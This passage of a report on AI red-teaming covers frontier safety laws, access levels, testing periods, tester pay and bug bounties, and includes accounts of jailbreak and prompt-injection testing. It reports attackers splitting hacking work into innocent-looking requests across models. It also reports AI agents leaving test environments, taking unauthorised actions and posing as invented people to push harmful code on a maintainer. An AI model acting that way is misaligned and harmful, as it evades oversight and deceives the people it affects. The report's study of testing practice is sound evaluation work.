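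| NIST guidance | Recommended | The developer | Anyone the developer chooses | Whoever the developer tells | Nothing binding |
| US voluntary hacking tests | They test the model's skill as an attacker | The NSA and other agencies | Government agencies | Government agencies | A request for up to 30 days' early access |

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to assess each model for catastrophic risk and to use outside testers where appropriate. Two employees spend a day typing well-known attack prompts into a new model, which refuses them all. The developer then reports in the system card that it found no catastrophic risk and used no outside testers.

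This test would probably satisfy California's law if the employees reasonably believed what they wrote. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor might well confirm that the developer had kept its promise. The test would be harder to defend in the EU, where testing must reflect the state of the art and a day of familiar prompts hardly does. A signatory to the Code would also need an outside evaluator or an exemption. Even there, someone at the Commission would have to check the testing behind the report.

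The state laws are better suited to catching false claims than weak tests. If the developer in this example had invented the test or hidden a successful attack, it could be fined. The threat of a fine is useful because purely voluntary disclosure does little to prevent false system cards. But a developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework also has a reason to keep the framework vague. Electricity companies had a similar reason not to look for problems when their regulator fined them for violations they had reported themselves.

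### What companies promise

Many developers had written frameworks before any law required them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared those of 12 companies using 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The paper gave each company a score on each criterion, with the supporting passages and reasoning.

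The scores ran from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers said low scores might be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company adopting the best practice found among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So part of the shortfall consists of promises that at least one competitor had already made. The gap was widest in governance, where a company combining the best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%.

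Open-ended red teaming is meant to find unknown risks, but most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for them. They mostly promised to test for harms already on a list, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Every company also scored below 25% on defining the level of risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A red team can't show that a model is too risky if the company hasn't defined how much risk is too much. Most frameworks also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. A company with such a framework can run a demanding test, get an alarming result and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

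However, the scores measure what companies wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may not match what they do. A company could score well by making precise promises it doesn't intend to keep, or score badly despite months of attacking its own models if it promised little. The researchers also scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and their scoring involved judgement. They took their criteria from earlier work whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study, so another group might have chosen different ones. A score of 18% is therefore weak evidence that a company's testing is poor, though it is good evidence that the company has made few commitments outsiders can hold it to.

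Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear explanation. Large developers can still weaken their commitments under California's law, but they must now publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks.

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

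1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

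If the companies keep these promises, the accord would fill some of the gaps in their frameworks. For instance, seven of the 12 companies in the earlier study scored zero on internal audit. The accord also covers fixing the problems that are found, which California's law does not.

But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and regulators gain no right to see the report. The auditor could satisfy the third layer by reviewing records of the company's tests, without running any attacks of its own.

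### Developers or government examiners?

The main argument for laws like California's is known as "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that detailed rules may soon be useless because AI changes so fast, but that waiting for better evidence could expose people to serious harm. AI companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own tests and safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules.

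Payment-card testing gives this argument some support. The rules for those tests were much more specific than California's, and many businesses still bought the least thorough test that would pass. If a law required, say, 200 hours of red teaming, companies might spend those hours on easy prompts.

Verification is still limited, though. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or demand the full results of a red-team exercise. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a first step and want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

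The report's list of contributors shows that checkers with no ties to the industry may be hard to find. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services. All three finished their work on the report before they moved.

The case for government examiners starts with a conflict of interest, since a developer has a reason to design a test it expects to pass. A government examiner has no product to sell, may know classified details about weapons and hacking, and can report to someone with the power to act. When news broke in May 2026 that the White House was considering government oversight of pre-release testing, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called this "a recognition that Big Tech cannot self-regulate" in a statement (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on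 AI*).

Both sides can cite incidents from 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These cases show that developers can lose control even of a test. But the public knows about them because the companies disclosed them, and "trust but verify" depends on such disclosure.

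The Federation of American Scientists objects that under EO 14409 the NSA both writes the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. This would take time and money, although the centres already have the secure buildings and technical staff. The public still could not tell a demanding classified test from an easy one.

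Governments can use both approaches. The EU requires developers to test and document their own models, and lets the Commission evaluate the models itself if it is not satisfied. The case for examiners at the few largest developers is much the same as the case for supervising large banks.

### Bills before Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress, none of them law as of 4 December 2026, would move federal policy towards examining advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reported that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of these models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. A bad evaluation result could then stop a release, whatever the developer had promised. None of the proposals would override stricter state laws.

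Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on how the regulator used its power to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get government approval before each release.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Liability could encourage thorough testing, because developers would bear more of the cost of flaws they missed. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed it immediately.

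## Scope, access and time

Before a penetration test or red-team exercise, somebody decides what the testers may attack, how much of the system they can see and how long they have. Each decision rules out some findings, however skilled the testers are. If a developer hires demanding testers but gives them only three days with a public chatbot, it has in effect chosen an easy test.

### Narrow scope in security testing

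A client can make a clean report more likely by leaving weak spots out of the scope. *The Validity of Penetration Tests* (Michel, 2017), an article for ISACA, a professional association of IT auditors, describes restrictions that Michel had seen as a working penetration tester. Some scopes left out the machines controlling who could log in, or banned basic methods of attack. Some tests ended before the testers had time to take over the network. In an extreme case, a client offered two internet addresses as a measure of the security of an entire cloud service. Such clients got their accreditation anyway, and some were baffled when testers with a wider scope later broke into the approved systems.

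The motive was often access to customers. Approval under FedRAMP, the US government's security scheme for cloud services, let companies compete for a federal IT budget that Michel put at more than $80 billion a year. A provider that wanted the business but cared little about security had a strong incentive to look for an easy test, and it chose and paid its own auditor.

A narrow scope can also be an honest mistake. Michel quoted Rob Joyce, who once ran the National Security Agency's hacking unit, on the difference between the technologies an organisation meant to use and those actually running on its network. If the client copies the scope from its own inventory, the test will miss any server the client forgot to list, and an attacker may well start there.

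Michel drew on professional experience and gave no count, so the article doesn't show how common these scopes are. Testers also earn more from wider tests, but the UK clients who described public bodies narrowing their CHECK tests had no such financial interest and gave similar accounts.

Unlike hired testers, bug hunters can ignore a programme whose scope they dislike. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, studied what hunters look for in a programme. In an opening survey, 56 hunters listed everything that affected their decisions, which the researchers reduced to 54 factors. A second survey collected 159 responses rating how much each factor mattered on a seven-point scale. The researchers then interviewed 24 hunters, for 43 minutes on average, to learn the reasons behind the ratings.

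They compared the factors in pairs and gave each one a worth, π, rather than averaging the ratings, because the step from "very" to "extremely" important may not equal the step from "moderately" to "very". The chance that a hunter prefers factor *j* to factor *k* is πⱼ / (πⱼ + πₖ). If scope were worth twice as much as another factor, hunters would prefer scope to that factor about two-thirds of the time.

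Hunters reported that scope was the top differentiator between programmes. They used it to judge their chances of finding a bug at all, which makes sense when a programme pays only for valid flaws. This evidence is self-reported, and people may not choose programmes the way they say they do. The sample also leans towards hunters with some success, because the researchers recruited mainly by messaging 586 people who had a public bug report from the first half of 2020.

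A company that narrows the scope of its bug bounty will probably attract fewer hunters and receive fewer reports, while one that narrows a penetration test still gets its testers, but they report fewer findings. Someone who doesn't know the scope can see either result as good news.

### Instructions for AI red teams

The instructions that testers receive set much of the scope of an AI red-teaming exercise. Michael Feffer, who led the 2024 comparison of six exercises, has since tried to measure how much their wording matters. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), he, Qian and colleagues first reviewed 228 earlier works, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones.

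They found that instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names a risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The others are the testers' expertise, the system and interface they attack, the actions they may take, their roles, the scoring method, the report format, the limits on time or attempts, whether all testers work at the same time, and the incentives. Instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks. Two exercises could therefore test the same model for the same kind of harm but differ in almost every other way.

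The researchers then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They took five real sets of instructions written for human testers at Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the testing company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) and at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broad version named only physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the most specific version added instructions for making a particular poison.

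This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. The same language model wrote 100 attack prompts from each set and aimed them at five target models, for 22,500 attacks. It used a published method to revise its prompts in response to the target's replies. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. After technical failures, 20,812 attacks remained.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Middling | Very specific |
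|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| **All attacks** | **18.3%** | **16.1%** | **17.3%** |

Overall, attacks succeeded more often with broad or very specific instructions than with moderately specific ones. But the advantage of very specific instructions came entirely from the psychological harm category. For the other two kinds of harm, attacks succeeded less often as instructions became more specific.

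Feffer and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Broad instructions let the attacker look for the harms the target is least protected against. Specific instructions concentrate the effort on one harm, which helps only if the target is poorly protected against it. Attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions about physical harm, but only about 5% of the time once the instructions mentioned loss of life or the poison. Developers have probably trained their models harder against weapons than against psychological harm. Moderately specific instructions may combine the drawbacks of both, because they limit the search without giving the attacker a concrete goal. The explanation fits the figures, but the experiment did not test it separately.

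Instruction length showed a similar pattern. Attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium-length ones and 19.2% with long ones. Perhaps short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows, while long ones supply useful context.

Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when the attacker had written definitions of harm (15.1% against 18.7%). The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition sets a boundary that may trigger a refusal. For instance, an attack prompt that borrows the definition's wording may be easier for the target to detect as harmful.

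The result about definitions is the weakest of these. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, but whether a set of instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from. The originals with definitions may have been worse in some other way, and five texts are too few to rule that out.

None of the effects was huge. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. By a common statistical measure, the level of detail, length, examples and definitions together explained about 6% of the variation in results. The main patterns appeared again when the researchers used a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

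A higher success rate doesn't always mean a better exercise. Crowd workers in the early exercises kept returning to the easiest harms, and an automated attacker given broad instructions may raise its success rate in the same way. A developer worried about one poison learns more from a 5% success rate on that poison than from a 14% rate on physical harm in general.

Simulation also can't show how people would respond to the same instructions. A human tester can ask the organisers what they meant, ignore advice that isn't working, get bored or learn from a colleague. The attacking model had been trained to resist harmful requests, and it refused to take part when the researchers switched on its step-by-step reasoning. A definition of harm might make such a model more cautious but help a paid tester see which results count. Feffer and colleagues present their work as a reason to run studies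 with human testers, not as a substitute for them.

The results still matter to anyone reading a system card, because a developer could lower its reported success rate, perhaps unintentionally, by asking testers to target only the harms it guards against best. The researchers recommend publishing the instructions with the results or, if the full text would be dangerous, at least describing them along the 13 dimensions.

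### What each level of access can show

If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester using the public product can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. To find out, the tester needs a version without refusal training, which developers call "helpful-only".

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classified the kinds of access an outside evaluator might get. They wanted to give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary for the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. They borrowed "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from security testing, but used them to describe how much of the model the tester can reach, not how much the tester knows about its design.

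With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the replies. This access can include the helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning and a switch to turn off the filters.

Grey-box testers have partial access to the model's internals. They may see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which may reveal a rare harmful reply without the hundreds of attempts a black-box tester would need. They may also be able to train the model further on chosen examples, which can bring out abilities that refusal training had hidden.

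White-box access lets the tester examine and change all of the model's internal signals, which can expose behaviour that prompts alone never produced. The developer can provide this access without handing over the weights (the numbers that make up the model) by letting the tester work through a controlled connection or at its offices.

| Access | What a successful attack shows | What it means if the tester finds nothing |
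|---|---|---|
| The public product, after release | Users can already cause this harm | Little about the model's abilities, which the filters may hide |
| The model with its safeguards, before release | The safeguards have a gap that the developer can still close | These methods failed, though others might work |
| The model without its safeguards | The model has a dangerous ability, even if ordinary users can't reach it | The model probably lacks the ability, if the tester prompted it well |
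| Word probabilities and further training | The model has an ability or tendency that ordinary prompts missed | Better evidence that nothing is hidden |
| Weights, or full use of the model's interior | The model can produce the behaviour when somebody alters its internal signals | The best evidence available, but still no proof |
| Internal documents | The developer's public claims don't match its records | The claims match the records the tester saw |

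In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) asked for much more than black-box prompting. It wanted access to both the helpful-only version of a model and the version meant for release, a way to switch safeguards on and off, and the ability to train the model further. It also wanted regular technical discussions with the developer's own evaluators that covered the results of internal tests.

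Documents can help testers as much as deeper access to the model. If a developer shares its red-team transcripts, an outsider can see whether the model resisted a serious attack or a feeble one. Charnock and colleagues divide this information into minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels. At the minimal level, an evaluator may get only a yes-or-no statement. For example, OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit evaluation group, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. At the comprehensive level, the evaluator would read the full internal reports.

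METR's assessment of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research shows how much an outside evaluation can depend on what the developer supplies. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This probably led to a better-informed judgement than the few tests alone could have supported, but it also made the judgement depend on the quality of Anthropic's information.

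Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels, and match them to three phrases in the Code:

- Black-box access with minimal information would count as "best practice". It might suit a small update or a low-risk model.
- Grey-box access with substantial information would be "the state of the art", for models with much greater abilities than their predecessors.
- White-box access with comprehensive information would be "more innovative", for cases such as a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

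This matching is the researchers' own reading of the Code, based on earlier literature and discussions with experts. If the Commission adopted it, a developer could call the lowest of the three levels best practice. A reader of a system card would therefore do better to check the actual access than the label.

### Testing periods and budgets

Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators have often had less time, according to published figures.

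| Test | Time or budget |
|---|---|
| The Code's norm for most evaluations | At least 20 business days |
| Outside evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | About a week |
| METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | 10 business days |
| Trajectory Labs' attacks on Claude Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards (2026) | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests |
| 10a Labs' attacks on the same safeguards (2026) | More than 6,700 prompts |
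| Anthropic's own automated attacker (2026) | Up to 400 calls to the model per session |

The figures for Sonnet come from Charnock and colleagues, and those for Mythos and Fable from Anthropic. They are not all comparable, because 10 days of access is calendar time, while 74 hours is working time, roughly two weeks for one person. METR's 10 days were half the Code's norm, but this doesn't prove a breach, because METR's own tests supplemented other evidence and the norm covers most but not all evaluations.

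A week is short compared with the time evaluators say they need. AISI's automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Its standard tests, which include some manual work and new attack strategies, take one to two weeks. Full expert red teaming can take several weeks. An evaluator with one week can therefore run known tests and try familiar attacks, but has little time to design an attack for the specific model or repeat an experiment that went wrong.

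AISI tries to make up for short testing periods by preparing its methods and even a draft report before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model. It plans to reserve the slow tests for models that do surprisingly well on the fast ones. This saves experts' time, but if a fast test misses a dangerous ability, nobody could end up running the slow one. AISI describes the reliability of this method as an open question.

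Test results also depend on the computing budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that performance in AISI's tests of hacking ability rose by up to 59% when the budget increased from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at the higher budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound, since an attacker with a larger budget could get more out of the same model.

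The number of attempts has a similar effect on tests of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. If every attempt had the same chance of success and attempts were independent, the chance of resisting all *n* attempts would be 0.9979ⁿ, or about 81% for 100 attempts and 12% for 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a model with a high score per attempt may still be vulnerable to someone who can keep trying. For some of its other tests, OpenAI accounts for this by counting the model as successful only if it resists every one of a set number of attempts.

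Persistent attackers also learn as they go, and safeguards that passed fixed tests have failed against testers who adapted their methods.

The case for longer testing periods rests largely on evaluators' accounts of what they had no time to do, and evaluators have an interest in getting more time. The budget experiment is stronger evidence because AISI measured what extra effort could bring out of a model. A similar comparison for human testers would be useful, with findings counted after one week and again after four.

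### Testing the model or the product

Customers usually get a model as part of a product, to which the developer has added standing instructions, filters, account checks and tools such as web search. Testing the model alone can give very different results from testing the whole product, and both results can be correct.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a clear case, because they are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 known flaws in a version of the Firefox browser, with the cyber safeguards off, and it wrote working attacks in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1 is the version for the general public. When its filters flag a request as harmful hacking, the request usually goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore says that Fable performs almost the same as the older model on cyber tasks. The Mythos result is relevant to vetted customers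 and to anyone who gets past the safeguards or steals the model, while the Fable result is relevant to other users.

The Firefox trials were also easier than a real attack in one respect, because the test version lacked the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a successful attack can do. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the AISI practice networks in that evaluation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A high score on those networks doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

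A system card may also report tests of something between the model alone and the complete product. Anthropic tested how the model handled harmful requests without standing instructions, and again on its claude.ai website with nearly the final instructions. The instructions made the answers safer. But both tests left out the real-time checks and later monitoring that Anthropic uses in practice, so neither covered the complete product.

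OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) likewise cover only the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The public product has further safeguards, so readers can't infer from the remaining 8.5% how often a real attacker would succeed.

A product isn't always safer than the model inside it. Letting a chatbot open web pages exposes it to instructions hidden in them. A product may also make a model more capable, so a test of the bare model might miss what a customer could achieve. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better at long hacking tasks when the surrounding software condensed the earlier steps so that the model could keep track of them. The company now asks outside evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least one test through Codex, its coding agent,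 because customers are likely to use the models that way.

Attackers can also use more than one product. Anthropic reported that Trajectory Labs' testers produced no complete working attack "using Fable 5.1 alone". The testers reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, they split the job into innocent-looking requests that Anthropic's rules allow, and four of those 10 led to a working attack after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, in which case Fable added little danger. But a sensible attacker might well combine models, and a test that counts only attacks made with one model could produce a clean report even though the combined attack succeeded.

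A useful programme would test the model without its safeguards to find out how bad a failure could be, and test the finished product to find out how likely a failure is. It would repeat the product test after major changes, because a new tool or a change in the filters can make the old result obsolete even if the model stays the same.

### Which limits are justified

Developers have good reasons to limit what testers can do. A helpful-only model might assist a malicious tester with a cyberattack, and transcripts of biology tests may contain dangerous details. These risks justify vetting testers, controlling where they work and keeping some results out of public reports, but not withholding the model from every outsider, since government testers and other specialists already handle such material. AISI, for instance, divides its staff into groups that see only what they need, and uses code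 names for companies and for each pre-release test.

Trade secrets justify similar precautions. A tester who can read a model's word probabilities might work out details of its design, and an evaluator who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues point to remedies from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, records of every action and rooms where auditors read documents on site. They conclude that developers can probably manage the risks. That seems right for most documents and for black-box access, but less certain for the deepest access, where some of the technical protections they discuss are still slow or awkward to use.

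Secrecy can matter to the evaluator as well. A developer may insist on watching every prompt to protect its model, but if it records the prompts, it could train the next model to pass them. AISI therefore wants guarantees against logging and doesn't want to reveal its whole method.

The safety of live systems has become a more serious concern as models act on their own. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes an AISI exercise in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent wrote harmful code for a real open-source project and posed as several invented people to try to get the maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic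 paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

An incident like this is a good reason to stop tests with open internet access until the testers can contain the agents. It is a weaker reason to keep a model from outside testers altogether, because many tests need no internet access. Banks already allow attacks on their live systems under CBEST, but AI agents are harder to control than hired testers, so an isolated copy of the system will often be the better choice. The report should then say that the test used a copy, since the result may not hold for the live system.

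Short testing periods are the hardest limit to defend. Developers usually set them to meet a release date, which they can move. The need to protect dangerous information or trade secrets doesn't justify giving a trusted evaluator one week instead of four, because an evaluator who wanted to leak something could do most of the damage in the first week. Longer periods do take up more of the developer's staff time, and the model may change so much in four weeks that the early results no longer apply, but testing a similar model early could reduce both problems.

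## How testers are paid

A tester with enough access and time still needs a reason to look for serious flaws, and pay is a large part of that reason. Companies pay testers a fixed fee, an hourly rate, a reward for each finding or a prize, and each arrangement makes some kinds of work more profitable than others.

### What each kind of pay encourages

Suppose a firm charges a fixed £12,000 for a ten-day test. If its testers stop after six days, the firm earns £2,000 a day instead of £1,200, and a client who cannot judge the work may never notice. An hourly rate removes the reason to stop early. But the tester then earns as much for typing familiar prompts as for devising a new attack, so the client needs someone who can tell the two apart.

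Bug bounties pay researchers only for results, so the researchers bear the risk of finding nothing. The security company Sophos offered up to $80,000 per flaw in 2025. About 420 researchers took part, and Sophos paid $59,400 for some 52 reports, or roughly $1,100 each. Even if every paid report came from a different person, almost nine in ten participants earned nothing.

A prize goes to whoever is first or best, so contestants risk working for no pay. They also have a reason to hide promising methods from each other until the contest ends.

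| Pay | How a tester earns more | What the test may miss | What a tester may lose by reporting a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Finishing sooner | Attacks that are slow or may not work | The next contract |
| Hourly rate | Working longer | Anything that takes unusual effort or invention | The next contract |
| Payment per finding | Reporting more flaws, or worse ones if rewards rise with severity | Flaws that take too long to find for the price | Nothing, unless the owner disputes the report |
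| Prize | Beating the other contestants | Anything the scoring ignores | Nothing, except the chance to use the method again |

Bounties and prizes largely solve the problem of testers who fear reporting bad news, because they pay testers for the flaws they find. The company still has a conflict of interest, since it usually decides whether a finding is valid and how severe it is, and can save money by rejecting or downgrading reports. Testers who feel cheated can go elsewhere, which limits this, but only after the company has treated some of them badly.

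### Google's experiment with higher rewards

The best evidence on how bug hunters respond to money comes from Google. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, after about a decade without substantial change. The largest increase was for Tier 0, the systems where a flaw could have worldwide effects. Rewards for Tier 3, the lowest tier, stayed the same.

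*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the flaws that hunters reported before and after the change. The data run from January 2023 to December 2024 and cover 957 distinct flaws from 487 people in the affected programmes. The comparison group is 367 flaws from 199 people in two Google programmes whose posted rewards had not changed, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software.

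The researchers measured the response as an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in flaws per month ÷ percentage change in average reward

An elasticity of 1 means that a 10% rise in rewards goes with 10% more flaws. The reward is the average Google paid per flaw, not the posted maximum.

Google's reviewers mark reports of exceptional quality as "high merit". Hunters submitted 1.50 of these reports a month before the change and 4.67 after it, a rise of 211%. The average reward for them rose 157%, from $5,064 to $13,017, so the elasticity is 211 ÷ 157, or 1.34. For flaws rated high severity or above, the monthly number rose 55% while the average reward rose 230%, so the elasticity is only 0.24.

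| Flaws | Per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.38 → 48.33 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High severity or above | 9.88 → 15.33 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.50 → 4.67 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |

The interval for high-merit flaws is so wide that the true response could be much weaker or much stronger than proportional. Tier 0 flaws had the highest elasticity, 7.24 (interval 2.20 to 32.44), but this reflects an increase of only about three flaws a month from a very low starting point.

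A higher reward can be worth paying even when elasticity is low. Google's approximate spending is the monthly number of flaws multiplied by the average reward. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in flaws, each additional high-merit flaw cost about $16,800, and each additional flaw of high severity or above cost about $17,100. (Many flaws probably belong to both groups.) These figures include the extra money Google paid for flaws it would have received anyway. They are large for a bug report but small compared with the cost of a serious break-in at a company of Google's size.

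It is less certain how much of the increase the rewards caused. Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then looked for a jump between the two. Tier 0 flaws jumped by 2.3 a month, more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.028). The researchers consider this the closest they came to causal evidence. The jump in high-merit flaws was less clear (p = 0.067), and the jumps in high-severity flaws and in all flaws combined could easily have been noise.

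The researchers also warn that hunters may have responded to changes at other companies or among brokers who buy flaws for secret use, and that the number of undiscovered flaws may have changed. They knew of no major change in competing bounties during the period. The two comparison programmes showed no significant increase in any type of flaw, which counts against a general surge in bug hunting. When the researchers left out flaws in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme in October 2024, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit flaws remained.

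Another weakness of the elasticities is that they rely on the average reward, which depends on which flaws are reported as well as on the posted rewards. In the comparison programmes, the average rose by 76% although the posted rewards stayed the same. An elasticity based on the average therefore partly compares the number of flaws with their quality. All the researchers were affiliated with Google and used the company's private data, so the analysis is hard for outsiders to repeat.

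### Why the crowd didn't grow

The number of people submitting their first report each month stayed about the same after the increase. But a small group of the newcomers were much more productive than earlier newcomers, and hunters already in the programme found more Tier 0 and high-merit flaws than before.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the programme attracts two kinds of people. Incidental researchers come across flaws while using a Google product or looking around as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but a larger reward won't help them find more flaws. Professionals earn part of their living from bounties and choose targets by the size of the reward. Most participants are incidental, which would explain why the total hardly changed, while a few professionals may have switched from other companies' bounties. The data don't include what the newcomers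 did before, so this explanation is plausible but untested. The newcomers may instead have worked harder because the pay was better.

To take an example with invented working times, suppose a skilled hunter can either find a $500 flaw every five hours, earning $100 an hour, or spend 200 hours on a Tier 0 system for a one-in-four chance of the top reward. At the old maximum, the Tier 0 search paid about $39 an hour on average, so the hunter would earn more by collecting easy flaws. At the new maximum, it paid about $126. The Google data fit a switch to harder targets, because the share of flaws from Tier 2 fell by about half while the shares from Tiers 0 and 1 rose.

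If a company wants serious findings, how steeply its payments rise with severity matters at least as much as its total budget. It could also sensibly pay more for the types of flaw that attackers actually exploit. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, recommends steering bug hunters towards those types of flaw.

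### Reports written by machines

Bounties depend on reports taking effort to write. Hunters who have to spend a day on a report will usually check that the flaw is real. If a language model lets them produce one in a minute, they may submit it without checking, and someone still has to read it.

The curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and televisions, ran a bounty from April 2019 that paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. According to blog posts by its founder, Daniel Stenberg, including *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se), more than 15% of reports were genuine in earlier years, but less than 5% were in 2025. The team therefore had to read over 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from fewer than seven. With an average reward of about $1,150, a report with a 5% chance of success was worth around $57 to its sender, far more than it cost to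 generate.

Stenberg tried to keep the bounty going. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, he added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The curl project stopped paying on 31 January 2026 and moved its reports from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub. GitHub suited the team poorly, so the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

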